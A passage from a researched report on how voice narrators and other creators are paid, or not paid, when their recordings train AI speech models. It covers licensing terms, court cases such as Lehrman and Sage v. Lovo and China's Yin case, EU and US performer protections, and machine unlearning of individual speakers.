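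This is a sensible way to price the right to leave. A customer halfway through a series of audiobooks is willing to pay to know that the voice will be available for the last one. Unlike Gayanne Potter, a creator who accepts two years' notice in exchange for a better rate at least knows how long leaving will take.

People who live in Illinois can't put their voices in the library. ElevenLabs doesn't give a reason in the addendum, but it's probably the state's biometric privacy act.

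The royalty covers the clone but not the general models. Under ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), which apply outside Europe, users give the company a perpetual, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to use what they upload, including their voices, to improve its services and develop new ones. The company promises not to sell anyone's voice as a standalone product without permission. Users can opt out of training, but this doesn't affect what ElevenLabs has already done with their recordings. Those who share content in the library also agree that, as far as the law allows, nobody owes them any other royalty for it.

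So a creator may earn a royalty on the clone but nothing on a general model that the same two hours of recordings helped to improve. For training, the arrangement is a buyout for no money. A company could pay for both uses, with a royalty on each clone and a share of the revenue from the underlying model.

### Funds for photographers

Stock image companies faced part of this problem earlier, because they had millions of images and could not tell which had contributed to a particular generated picture. Shutterstock (2024) describes a Contributor Fund that pays out an average of 20% of the company's revenue from licensing datasets, shared among contributors according to how much of each person's content and metadata the customer bought.

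Shutterstock's 20% is a share of what a developer pays for the data, while Ethovox's 3.6% would be a share of what the finished model earns, so the two cannot be compared directly. If a developer pays Shutterstock once for a dataset and then sells a model for ten years, the photographer gets part of that one payment. The fund also takes in money from AI images that customers download through Shutterstock's own site, and those payments can continue. For most outside models, though, the photographer's deal is closer to a buyout negotiated by an agent.

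The photographers didn't choose it at the start either. Shutterstock launched its datasets in July 2021, relying on a clause in its contributor terms about developing new features and products. It added an opt-out in January 2023, but only for future datasets.

The best public figures on individual payments are from 2023. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reports that the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke asked 58 others what the fund had paid them and how many images they had. The median payment was $0.0069 per image. At that rate, a photographer with the median portfolio of 2,112 images would have received about $15. Kneschke multiplied the median payment by Shutterstock's 615 million images to estimate a total of $4.24 million. The estimate is rough, based on a small sample of people he could reach, and Shutterstock didn't confirm it.

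Contributors to a fund also depend on a business that can shrink. Shutterstock (2026) reported that revenue from the division that includes data licensing fell 47% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, to $21 million. The company warned that the timing of deliveries can shift this figure between quarters, so one bad quarter doesn't show a trend, but even a temporary fall can leave a photographer with less than they had budgeted for.

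Adobe pays a bonus to people whose stock images it used to train its Firefly image models. When Adobe (2023) announced the first bonus, it said the payment was "not guaranteed" and at its discretion. Adobe based the bonus on every approved image a contributor had ever submitted, with extra weight for the number of licences sold for those images in the past year. A year later Adobe (2024) told contributors that their ordinary licensing income already covered Firefly training. That year's bonus covered videos of any age, but only those photos and illustrations approved in the preceding twelve months.

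Adobe paid another bonus on 17 September 2026, based on the content it had considered for Firefly training in the year to 2 June and the licences that content sold. Contributors have now been paid in several years, unlike most narrators. But the bonuses mainly reward people for supplying new material that sells. An image used to train the first model in 2023 may still influence later models without counting towards a later bonus, and the photographer has no contract to enforce if Adobe stops paying bonuses.

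### Whether small payments are worth making

Kneschke thought two-thirds of a cent per image was unfairly low. Defenders of buyouts argue that such small sums cost more to administer than they are worth, and critics of continuing payments can use the same figure to support that argument.

Companies can keep that cost down by letting small sums build up. ElevenLabs normally pays every week, but waits until a creator is owed at least $10. A scheme that paid narrators $2.93 a year could pay them every four years and still be cheap to run, although few people would be enthusiastic about it.

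Supporters of continuing payment should probably concede that a small payment may also be the right one. If a recording is one part in 100,000 of what makes a model work, its share of the contributors' pool should be small, and the remaining question is whether the pool itself is fair. Continuing payment gives a large sum only to people whose voices customers choose, or whose recordings make up a large part of a small dataset.

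Another option is to pay into a shared fund instead of paying the individuals who were recorded. The American musicians' union banned its members from making records between 1942 and 1944, partly because recorded music was replacing live musicians. The record companies ended the dispute by paying a royalty on each record into a fund, which hired musicians to give free public concerts. The money went to musicians who needed work, whether or not they had played on the records.

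A similar fund for narrators could pay for professional training or health insurance, or commission human-read audiobooks. This would suit a foundation model, where a single payment of $2.93 is little use to a narrator but 100,000 such payments total $293,000. The fund's weakness is that narrators who agreed to AI training would be subsidising colleagues who refused, some of whom regard those who agreed as having betrayed them.

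### What happens if the developer fails

A share of revenue is worth nothing if there is no revenue. Replica Studios, SAG-AFTRA's earlier partner, closed after failing to raise enough money or reach a profit, and MultiLingual reported that it was looking for a buyer. Lovo, the speech company that the actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are suing, filed for liquidation in May 2026. It estimated its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026), and a judge paused the actors' case. The actors say Lovo never had proper permission, so this isn't a case of a failed revenue share, but Lovo's few assets suggest how risky it is to rely on a small speech company having income in 2036.

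The Ethovox agreement partly addresses this. SAG-AFTRA can demand financial guarantees from the company with 30 days' notice. The agreement also treats revenue-share payments as wages, and US bankruptcy law puts recent unpaid wages, up to a limit, ahead of most other unsecured debts. This priority protects money the contributors have already earned but not what they would have earned over the next ten years, which is one reason to keep the session fee.

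In 2025 Synthesia set aside company shares worth up to $1 million for actors behind its avatars, favouring those whose avatars were popular or who had helped with its marketing. Investors had valued the company at about $2.1 billion that January, so the pool was about 0.05% of the company. The actors also get ordinary fees.

Unlike royalties, shares don't require anyone to trace a recording from one model to the next, because a shareholder benefits from everything the company makes, including successor models. Investors valued Synthesia at about $4 billion in January 2026, so on paper the actors' shares had roughly doubled in value without any new use of their avatars. But shareholders in a private company often can't sell their shares, and later investors can dilute their stake, just as new recordings dilute an Ethovox contributor's. Shares also tie the actor's return to the whole business,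 so an actor with a very popular avatar could do worse than one with an unpopular avatar at a more successful company.

### Music licences and who gets the money first

The largest AI licences in the arts are in music, where a few companies and collecting societies control most of the rights. A collecting society licenses works for many members and divides the proceeds among them. In September 2025 the Swedish society STIM launched a collective licence for training AI on its members' songs. Developers pay when they train and then share revenue. The first licensee, a start-up called Songfox, uses outside software that is supposed to trace generated music back to the songs that influenced it.

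This is close in form to what narrators would want, with money at the start, more later and an organisation to collect it. In 2024 the German society GEMA proposed a licence that would take 30% of a music generator's net income. A society that controls a large part of the repertoire can ask for far more than a union whose members compete with free LibriVox recordings.

Universal Music settled its copyright suit against Udio, a music generator, in October 2025 and licensed it to build a new subscription service. Warner Music settled with Udio's competitor Suno a month later, in a deal that required Suno to replace its existing models with licensed ones during 2026. Both record companies said that artists could choose whether to take part. Warner said this choice covered the use of artists' names, likenesses and voices in new AI songs.

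The companies kept the prices private. An artist can't tell how much of a settlement was for past training, how much was for future training, or how the label calculated the artist's share. A session singer is worse off, because STIM represents songwriters and publishers, and someone who only sang on a record gets nothing from its licence. The label usually owns the recording, and the session singer usually took a flat fee.

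This is a serious objection to continuing payment as companies usually arrange it. The money goes to whoever owns the rights, so a narrator on a buyout would get the same amount whether the licence paid the publisher a single fee or 5% of the model's revenue forever.

The reply is that the rules can specify the split. When online and satellite radio services in the United States use a legal licence to play recordings, the law gives half the royalties to the owner of the recording, 45% to the featured artists and 5% to backing musicians and singers. The artists' money doesn't pass through the label. The Ethovox agreement also directs payment to the performer or the performer's agent, even for an old recording that a publisher owns. A union with enough members, or a legislature, could make a developer that licensed audiobooks do the same.

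### Licences that nobody can refuse

Legislatures could go further and replace individual permission with a payment set by law. In December 2025 a committee convened by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed this for AI training. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and the owners could not refuse. Once developers started selling a product, they would pay a percentage of their revenue, at rates set by a government-appointed committee. A single non-profit body would collect the money and pass it on through organisations for each type of work.

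This would guarantee some payment, which the fair use rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* did not. It would also remove the expense of negotiating with thousands of people, and a lone poet would be paid at the same rate as a large publisher. Payment would depend on revenue, so it would continue as long as the product sold.

This approach takes away the right to say no. A German dubbing actor who has given up Netflix work over a training clause would gain very little from a law that imposed the clause and added a royalty. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, had a different objection. It wanted an exception for data mining that let owners opt out, much like the European one.

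The European Parliament took a third position in a non-binding resolution in March 2026. It called for fair payment and much fuller disclosure of training data, and supported voluntary collective licences in each creative sector. It rejected a global licence that would let developers train on everything for a flat fee. Owners could still refuse to license their work, but developers might not buy voluntary licences, especially if they think a copyright exception already covers their training.

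For narrators, the choice between the two proposals matters less than whether performers get their own share. Both are based on copyright, which a narrator on a buyout has usually signed away. India's collecting body would need an organisation for performers, or a rule like the American one for radio, before audiobook royalties reached narrators.

Developers have a different complaint about compulsory payment, that a percentage of revenue ignores how much a company took. If two speech companies each earned $10 million a year, a 2% levy would charge both $200,000, even if one was already paying its actors $360,000 on Ethovox's terms and the other had scraped a few hundred thousand hours from the web. The first company would be paying twice for the same thing and partly funding compensation for the second's scraping.

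Many European countries have dealt with a version of this for decades, through levies on blank tapes, discs and devices that people may use for private copying. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Spain could not apply its levy indiscriminately to equipment sold for business use. An AI levy could similarly give credit for recordings that a company had licensed directly, and exempt companies below a certain size. To claim the credit, developers would need records of where their training data came from. Many don't have these now, but they would probably start keeping them if each documented hour reduced their levy.

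## Whether an older agreement covers AI training

A narrator has little bargaining power if an old contract already gave away the right to train AI on a recording. Contracts from 2005 rarely mention training, so whether they allow it depends on how a court reads words that both sides wrote with other uses in mind. American judges have decided similar disputes, which lawyers call new-use cases, for decades, because film studios and publishers kept finding new ways to sell old work.

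### From film to television, video and e-books

In 1930 Hans Bartsch sold Warner Bros. the film rights to a German musical play, including the right to license and exhibit the films throughout the world. MGM acquired the rights in 1935, made the film *Maytime* and licensed it for television in 1958. In *Bartsch v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (1968), the federal appeals court in New York had to decide whether the 1930 contract allowed the television license.

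Judge Henry Friendly described two tests for reading such a contract. The narrow test limits a licence to the uses its words unambiguously include, while the broad test extends it to any use that reasonably falls within the medium it describes. Friendly chose the broad test, and MGM won. He reasoned that if the words are wide enough to cover a new use, the seller should have negotiated an exception. It also hurt the Bartsch side that Bartsch was an experienced businessman and that informed people in the film industry could already foresee television in 1930.

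*Cohen v. Paramount Pictures* (1988) reached the opposite result. In 1969 Herbert Cohen licensed a song for the film *Medium Cool*. The licence allowed showings in cinemas and on television, and Cohen kept all other rights. Paramount later sold the film on videocassette. The federal appeals court in California held that the licence didn't cover videocassette sales, because home video had not reached the American market in 1969 and copyright law exists partly to protect authors.

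*Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998) involved the largest gap between a fee and later earnings. Disney paid Igor Stravinsky $6,000 in 1939 to use *The Rite of Spring* in *Fantasia*, then released the film on video in 1991 and took in more than $360 million. The New York appeals court said that judges should favour neither side and should read the words in their most reasonable sense, and that whoever wanted a different result should have bargained for it. Stravinsky had let Disney record the music "in any manner, medium or form" for a motion picture, which the court thought broad enough to include video. It sent a separate question about the licence back for trial.

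The same neutral approach helped authors in *Random House v. Rosetta Books* (2001). Random House tried to stop Rosetta, a start-up, from selling e-books of eight novels by Kurt Vonnegut, William Styron and Robert B. Parker. The authors had given Random House the right to sell the works "in book form", and the judge thought that wording probably didn't include e-books, which he treated as a separate medium. He refused to block the sales while the case continued, and the appeals court upheld his decision.

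These results differ largely because of the contracts' wording. Cohen's licence listed the permitted media and reserved the rest, while Stravinsky's covered any medium. A contract that explicitly mentions future technology usually helps the buyer even more. The actor Mickey Rooney sued over videocassettes of his old films and lost in 1982, because his contracts allowed the studios to show the films by present or future means. In 2014 HarperCollins won a dispute over e-book rights to the children's novel *Julie of the Wolves* under a 1971 contract that mentioned electronic means not yet invented.

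In all these cases, though, the audience got the same film or novel in a new format.

### The two tests applied to one clause

Suppose a narrator recorded an audiobook in 2005 under this invented clause: "The Publisher may reproduce and distribute the Recording, in whole or in part, in all media now known or later devised." The publisher now wants to use the recording in three ways.

| Use in 2026 | Narrow test | Broad test |
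|---|---|---|
| Stream the audiobook | Covered, because the clause expressly includes later media | Covered |
| License it to train a foundation voice model | Probably not covered | Arguable |
| Sell a clone of the narrator | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The publisher's best argument is that training requires copying the recording, the clause permits copying, and speech models were devised later. The narrator can answer that a speech model isn't a "medium" for the audiobook, because its users hear none of it. The narrator has the better reading, but a judge who follows Friendly's reasoning might say that a seller who agreed to "later devised" took the risk of unexpected uses. No US appeals court appears to have applied either test to AI training.

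The clone is an easier case because it speaks words the narrator never recorded. The publisher would be selling the ability to make new recordings, which is hard to describe as distributing the old recording "in whole or in part".

Small changes to the clause could reverse these answers. If it let the publisher use the recording "for any purpose", the narrator would lose the argument about what a medium is. If it allowed use "for sale as an audiobook", the publisher would probably lose on training under both tests.

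The parties would also argue about what people could foresee in 2005. Companies were already selling text-to-speech software built from actors' recordings, so the publisher could say the use was foreseeable. But developers at the time usually hired someone to read a special script, as IBM apparently did with Greg Marston, and had much less use for finished audiobooks.

The new-use tests help only a narrator who licensed the recording. Many contracts instead transfer the copyright, and the buyer can then copy the recording without a clause permitting it. A developer with a good fair use defence would not need a copyright licence, whether the narrator licensed or transferred the copyright. A narrator who transferred the copyright has to rely on a promise that limited how the buyer could use the recording, or on rights in their voice. The leading US case on AI voices involved both.

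### What Lovo told two actors

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York who sold recordings on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025), a decision of 10 July 2025, sets out their account. J. Paul Oetken, a federal judge in New York, was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so he had to assume their account was true, and the actors have not yet had to prove it.

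In October 2019 a Fiverr user called "tomlsg" asked Sage for some recordings. When she asked what they were for, he said they were test scripts for radio adverts, which would "only be consumed internally" and so would "not require rights of any sort". She asked him to confirm that nobody would broadcast them, and he repeated his answer. Sage delivered the recordings for $400. The actors say that tomlsg was Tom Lee, a co-founder of the speech company Lovo.

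In May 2020 another anonymous user hired Lehrman for $1,200 to make recordings for "research purposes". Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the scripts would be used only for that research project. The user promised that they would "not be used for anything else" and agreed not to rearrange them. Lovo's lawyers later identified the user as a Lovo employee.

Three years later, the two actors heard a narrator on the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* who sounded exactly like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was selling subscribers clones of both their voices, calling Lehrman's "Kyle Snow" and Sage's "Sally Coleman". Lovo had also played investors part of Sage's recording beside the cloned version, and posted the presentation on YouTube.

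When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo replied that its use was "fully permissioned". It said the two voices were not popular, that sales were "negligible" and that it had removed them. The actors say Lovo kept offering both voices, and that one of them, Kyle Snow, had been the software's default.

### Which claims survived

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The messages plausibly set binding limits on use |
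| New York's law on commercial use of a voice | Survived | The law covers clones of living people |
| New York's consumer protection laws | Survived | Lovo allegedly sold subscribers rights it did not have |
| Copyright in the clip that Lovo played to investors | Survived | Lovo used Sage's actual recording |
| Copyright in recordings used for training | Dismissed, but the actors could try again | The complaint did not explain what training involved |
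| Copyright in the clones' speech | Dismissed | Copyright does not prevent imitation |
| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Dismissed | The voices were the actors' product, not a brand, and false claims about licences did not count |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and alleged no recoverable loss |

The contract claim depended on a rule that some agreements must be in writing, including those that the parties can't complete within a year. Lovo argued that the rule applied and that a few chat messages didn't satisfy it. The actors replied that their contracts concerned only the delivery of the files, which took much less than a year.

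Oetken disagreed with the actors about that. He wrote that the promises had nothing to do with delivery and were "essentially indefinite restrictions on use", so the agreements had to be in writing. But he found that the messages could plausibly meet that requirement, even though Lovo's people had used screen names, and he let the claim proceed.

His description matters for recordings that stay in use for years, where a developer usually relies on a permission with no end date. The "research only" restriction had no end date either, so Lovo couldn't argue that it lapsed once the company had paid and the job was over.

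Lovo also relied on Fiverr's standard terms. One paragraph gave buyers all the intellectual property rights in the work they bought, but the next gave buyers of voice-overs only "basic rights", which let them use a recording "forever and for any purpose" except in commercials and similar adverts. Buyers had to pay extra to use a recording to promote a product or in broadcast adverts, and Lovo admitted that it had not paid extra. *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* describes this as a licence for non-commercial use, but the terms allowed more than that.

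Without the messages, Lovo could have argued that training a model was one of the "any purpose" uses it had already bought. Oetken thought it plausible that the messages overrode the standard terms. He thought that, on the actors' account, neither academic research nor making test scripts for radio adverts included building a commercial model. An actor who accepted the standard terms without asking questions would have a much weaker case about training, even if the recording, fee and clone were the same.

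### What the judge decided about copyright

Oetken dismissed the actors' copyright claim over AI training without deciding whether training infringes copyright. The actors said repeatedly in their complaint that Lovo had used their voices "to train Genny", its speech generator, but never explained what training is. He therefore couldn't tell which of a copyright owner's rights Lovo was supposed to have infringed. He said that the claim might be "straightforward" to fix and let the actors try again. He also left open a fair use defence, which Lovo had raised in a single sentence.

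Oetken permanently rejected the claim about the clones' speech, because US copyright law allows imitation. The actors claimed only that Genny generated new speech in their voices, not that it reproduced their original recordings. He thought they were really asking for copyright in a voice, which the law doesn't provide.

Under this reasoning, copyright could restrict the copying a developer does during training without restricting the finished clone. A developer with a valid licence to copy the recordings would owe nothing more under copyright law, however much speech the clone generated.

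The New York Civil Rights Law gave the actors better protection. It requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's voice for advertising or trade. Lovo argued that because the state had added digital replicas of dead performers to its laws in 2021, it must have meant to leave out the living. Oetken replied that New York courts already treated digital images of living people as covered, so the legislature had no need to add them. He saw no reason to treat voices differently. He wrote that a voice clone might be even more harmful because a short recording could produce a voice "capable of saying anything, forever".

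This law normally gives people only one year to sue after the first publication. Lovo had published much of the disputed material more than a year before it was sued. But a clone keeps producing new clips, and Oetken thought each might count as a new publication. If other judges agree, a company that sells a clone for ten years could still be sued in the tenth year.

He was more cautious about trademark law. If a working actor's voice counted as a trademark, he wrote, the actor could sue a newcomer who happened to sound similar. The fraud claim failed partly because New York compensates victims of fraud for what they lost, not for what they might have earned. The actors had received the agreed fees and hadn't put a figure on what their recordings were worth.

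### Why the training claim remains undecided

The actors filed a more detailed complaint on 31 July 2025. Pollock Cohen's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (2025), a brief by their law firm, explains the new version of the training claim. The actors allege that Lovo converted each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how the energy at different frequencies changes over time, and then trained its system to produce matching speech. Their lawyers say this training involved copying the recordings at least hundreds of thousands of times.

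The brief also alleges that Lovo used the original recordings again whenever it updated Genny or one of the clones. If so, each update involved new copying, which would be a separate use under copyright law. That argument wouldn't work against a developer that trained once, deleted the audio and built later models from the parameters alone.

Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss the new claim too. It argued that training was fair use and that any copying was too minor to count. The actors answered that Lovo had copied commercial voice recordings to make more commercial voice recordings, so its purpose was the same as theirs. They said Kyle Snow had been the default voice from 2021 to September 2023, and Lovo claimed over two million customers by January 2023.

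ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI lawsuits, lists 5 May 2026 as the deadline for both sides to finish collecting evidence. Lovo filed for liquidation on 27 May, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Oetken paused the case the next day, less than three weeks before a hearing on the training claim. Little of what the actors may have learned about how Lovo trained its models seems to be public.

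The bankruptcy court listed Lovo as a "no-asset" case, which usually means creditors recover little or nothing, according to the Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy*. Bloomberg Law reports that Lovo estimated its debts at $17,788, so it can't have valued the actors' claims highly. The July 2025 opinion is still useful to other performers, but it isn't a final judgment and other judges don't have to follow it.

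### The Yin case and the owner of a recording

Lovo got its recordings directly from the actors. In China, the Beijing Internet Court dealt with a more common arrangement, in which a company that owned a recording passed it to an AI developer. The voice actor, whose surname is Yin, had made a recording for a media company. She later found videos on popular apps that used her voice to say things she had never recorded. The voice had passed through five companies, as China's Supreme People's Court describes in a summary translated in National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025):

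1. A Beijing media company commissioned the recording and owned the copyright.
2. It gave the audio to a software company, with permission to use, copy and modify it for commercial or non-commercial purposes. The software company used Yin's recording alone to make a text-to-speech product.
3. A Shanghai company sold the product on its cloud platform.
4. A Beijing technology company ordered it on behalf of a customer.
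5. That customer, another Beijing company, offered the voice to the public on its own platform.

SHINE's *Voice actor compensated US$34,000 in China's first AI infringement case* reports that the app sold the voice as "Moxiaoxuan".

The court ruled for Yin in April 2024. Chinese law protects a person's voice in much the same way as their likeness, and the court held that this protection extends to an AI voice if listeners can identify the speaker from its tone, intonation and pronunciation. The media company's copyright did not include authority over AI use of the voice, as the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk explains. It therefore could not give the software company that authority, even though its permission covered modification and commercial use. The companies needed Yin's express consent.

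Yin had asked for 600,000 yuan, and the court awarded 250,000, or about $34,500. It considered the circumstances of the infringement, the prices of similar products and how often people had played the voice. The media company and the software company had to pay because they were at fault. The software company and the app's operator had to apologise, but the operator owed no money. According to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the court accepted that the operator had paid a reasonable price and had reason to believe that somebody had authorised the product. None of the parties appealed.

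The customer at the end of the chain did not have to pay damages because it had bought the voice in good faith, but it still had to apologise, and the product was no longer available. The decision was much worse for the owner of the recording. In the 2005 example above, the publisher might persuade an American court that "all media" includes training, but under the reasoning in *Yin*, it could still lack the authority to license a recognisable clone.

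Yin won because listeners could recognise her, so the decision helps narrators much less when their recordings trained a foundation voice model. The Supreme People's Court named *Yin* a "typical case" in May 2025, which encourages lower courts to follow it. But Marks & Clerk has since reported a Chinese ruling that an AI voice did not infringe anyone's personality rights, so performers can't count on winning every dispute over a similar voice.

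### Laws that limit broad grants

Lehrman and Sage had to show that Lovo broke its promises or lacked their written consent. Some laws protect performers even when they signed a very broad contract.

| Rule | Does it reach training of a general model? | Does it reach clones? | Can a performer waive it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: grants limited to the contract's purpose | Yes | Yes, when someone copies the performance to build one | No, but the contract can name the use |
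| Germany: extra pay for uses unknown at signing | Yes, if training was unknown then | Probably, on the same condition | No |
| Germany: later adjustment of pay | Yes, in principle | Yes, in principle | No |
| EU directive, Articles 18 to 22 | Yes, when someone trains under a licence | Probably, on the same condition | Not Articles 19 to 21; it depends on the country for 18 and 22 |
| California and New York: vague replica clauses | No | Yes | No, but a lawyer or union can make the clause valid |

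German courts read broad copyright grants narrowly. If a contract doesn't name each type of use, they allow only the uses that the parties' shared purpose requires. An audiobook publisher needs to copy, sell and stream a reading, but doesn't need to train a speech model. So the 2005 clause probably wouldn't cover training in Germany, despite the words "all media".

The publisher can avoid this result by naming training in the contract. That is one reason why the wording of Netflix's AI clause matters.

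Germany also has special rules for uses that nobody knew about at signing, but they treat authors and performers differently. Until the end of 2007, an author couldn't grant rights for unknown uses at all. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2002 that this ban didn't protect performers. Authors who have signed since 2008 can grant such rights in writing, but they are owed separate pay, and they can withdraw the grant until three months after the other side sends notice of the new use. (A transitional law also gave many publishers these rights under older contracts unless the author objected.)

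Performers have no equivalent right to withdraw, so the novelist and the narrator of the same audiobook can have quite different rights. Since March 2017, a performer has been entitled to separate, fair payment when a company starts a use that the contract allowed but that was unknown when it was signed. That rule generally applies only to contracts signed since then, so it wouldn't help the narrator from 2005.

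Courts would also have to decide when AI training became a known use. German courts usually treat a use as known once it is technically possible and commercially significant. Training a speech model on thousands of audiobooks probably didn't meet both conditions in 2005, but it certainly does in 2026. A contract from 2018 would be much harder to judge.

The adjustment rule helps more performers. It lets authors and performers demand more money if their pay turns out to be disproportionately low compared with what a work earns, whether or not anyone foresaw the success. They can also make this claim against a company that licensed the rights from the original buyer. A collective agreement can replace the claim if it gives them a fair share of later earnings.

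Marcus Off, the German voice of Jack Sparrow in the first three *Pirates of the Caribbean* films, used this rule against Disney. The Federal Court of Justice decided in 2012 that dubbing a leading role was a significant enough contribution to qualify, and a Berlin court awarded him about €180,000 in 2016. A performer whose clone earned millions would have a similar argument, but a narrator who supplied five of the 615,000 hours used to train a model would find it much harder to show that their fee was out of proportion to their share of the earnings.

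### The EU's rules on pay and information

The EU's 2019 copyright directive requires similar protection across the union. Each article does a different job:

- Article 18 entitles authors and performers to "appropriate and proportionate" pay when they license or transfer their exclusive rights.
- Article 19 requires the other side to report at least once a year on how it has used the work, what the work earned and what the contributor is owed.
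- Article 20 lets contributors claim more when their original pay was disproportionately low, unless a collective agreement has a comparable procedure.
- Article 21 gives them a voluntary way to settle disputes about Articles 19 and 20 without going to court.
- Article 22 lets them take back exclusive rights that nobody is using.

None of these articles mentions AI, but they should still apply if a publisher licenses its audiobooks for training, because the licence brings in revenue from the recorded performances. The narrator could use Article 19 to ask what the publisher earned, and then Article 20 to claim a larger share. It is less clear whether the developer's later sales would count, since customers pay for the model and never receive the performance.

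If the developer relies on the EU's exception for text and data mining, there is no licence and so no fee to share. The right to take back unused rights wouldn't help much, because a publisher that still sells the audiobook is using the recording.

Companies can't use a contract to avoid Articles 19 to 21. The directive doesn't protect Article 18 in the same way, and it lets each country decide whether contributors can waive their rights under Article 22. The duty to report has applied to older contracts since June 2022, so a narrator who signed in 2005 can rely on it. But countries can limit this duty when a contribution is not significant to the whole work, and a company might argue that one reading in a huge dataset is not significant. The narrator could answer that the relevant work is the audiobook, to which the reading is obviously significant.

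### Vague replica clauses in California and New York

California and New York have each made some digital replica clauses unenforceable since 1 January 2025. A performer can challenge a clause only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It allows a company to use a replica in place of work that the performer would otherwise have done in person.
2. It doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically.
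3. The performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica terms nor a union whose agreement covers replicas.

California's law applies to new replica performances recorded on or after that date, even if the contract is older. If the publisher in the 2005 example relied on "later devised" to use a clone of the narrator's voice for a sequel, and the narrator had signed without a lawyer or a union, the clause would probably be unenforceable. The rest of the contract would remain in force, so the publisher could keep selling the original audiobook.

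The first condition may not cover every use of a clone. A clone that reads a sequel clearly replaces the narrator, but nobody would have hired the narrator to read out millions of personal emails, so a company that uses a clone for this could argue that the law doesn't apply.

Neither law restricts training a foundation voice model. Both concern replicas that people can identify as a particular performer, so a vague clause about improving "AI systems" could remain enforceable even if a vague clause about clones did not. When a replica clause fails, the company loses its contractual permission, but the performer isn't automatically paid and may have to sue over the use of their voice, as Lehrman and Sage did.

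An unrepresented performer can't simply sign the protection away, but the company can satisfy either law by describing the uses. A clause allowing a clone to narrate "audiobooks, advertisements and customer service calls" might be specific enough, and a newcomer who needed the job would probably still sign it.

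## Whether consent can be withdrawn after training

A narrator may agree to training, or find out that an old contract allowed it, and later want to withdraw consent. The company's options depend on which of four things the narrator wants it to stop.

| What the narrator wants stopped | What the company has to do | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the recording | Take the file off its servers | Easy, but other people keep their copies |
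| Use in future training | Leave the recording out next time | Easy if the company knows whose recordings it has |
| Sale of a clone | Switch off the voice | Easy if the clone runs on the company's own servers |
| Operation of a model trained on many people | Shut the model down, or remove one person's influence | Shutting it down is easy but drastic, and nobody can reliably remove one person |

The first three take little effort if the company has decent records. ElevenLabs could switch off a voice clone in minutes, but to protect its customers it lets them keep using a voice for up to two years after its owner leaves the library. The last is much harder, because if one of a model's 10,000 contributors withdraws, the developer will want to keep what the model learned from the other 9,999.

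### How a recording stays in a model

Each clip slightly changes the model's parameters during training, and the next clip, probably from another speaker, changes the same parameters again, so no parameter ends up reflecting only one speaker's recordings.

A developer cannot subtract one speaker from a trained model the way a teacher can take one pupil out of a class average, because each change during training depends on all the changes before it. To undo the effect of a clip used on the first day, the developer would have to work out how every later change would have differed, which amounts to training the model again.

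Most of what a speech model learns from a narrator is general, such as how English speakers stress a question, so leaving out one narrator among thousands makes no noticeable difference. But a model can also memorise a passage well enough to reproduce it almost exactly. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* draws this distinction in its report on a German case about songs. A model is more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times in the training data, as a hit song does. An audiobook chapter may appear only once or twice, though some LibriVox readings are in several datasets.

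A model may imitate a narrator's voice convincingly without being able to repeat a single sentence the narrator recorded. A developer that stops its model from repeating memorised passages may therefore still have a model that can clone the narrator's voice.

### Three ways to take someone out

The surest method is to delete the person's recordings and retrain the model from scratch, which researchers call exact unlearning. As long as the new model doesn't start from the old parameters, it can't have learned anything from the deleted recordings. But *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) points out that this can take a lot of computation for a large model. The larger Raon model took about 9,000 hours of processor time, and no company would want to repeat that whenever somebody withdrew. A company could save up the requests until it next trained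 a model from scratch, but contributors might then wait a year or more.

In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to prepare for withdrawals before training. A developer divides the contributors into, say, 20 groups, trains a separate model on each group, and combines the models' answers. If one person leaves, the developer retrains only the model for that person's group. The developer can also add each group's data in stages, save a copy of the model after each stage, and restart from the last copy made before that person's data was added.

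The savings shrink quickly as more people leave. If 20 people from random groups withdraw, they affect about 13 of the 20 models on average. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, and combining the answers of 20 models works better for classifying images than for generating one natural-sounding sentence.

Approximate unlearning changes the trained model directly so that it behaves roughly as if it had never trained on the person's recordings. This usually takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, but the developer can't be certain that nothing is left, because tests detect only the kinds of traces they were designed to detect.

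### Experiments on removing a speaker

In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a version of VoiceBox, a model that can imitate anyone from a three-second sample. They used Libriheavy's 50,000 hours of LibriVox readings, then tried to remove the model's ability to imitate ten randomly chosen readers, with about 20 minutes of audio each. Software scored how closely the model's speech matched the voice in a sample, with higher scores for closer matches.

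| Version of the model | Match to the ten readers | Match to other speakers | Words wrong when imitating the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained from scratch without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Pushed away from its old responses to the ten | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Taught to answer the ten with random voices | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

Retraining VoiceBox without the ten readers was the most thorough way available to remove them, but it hardly changed the score because VoiceBox can imitate people it has never trained on. The third version stopped imitating the readers but got nearly half its words wrong.

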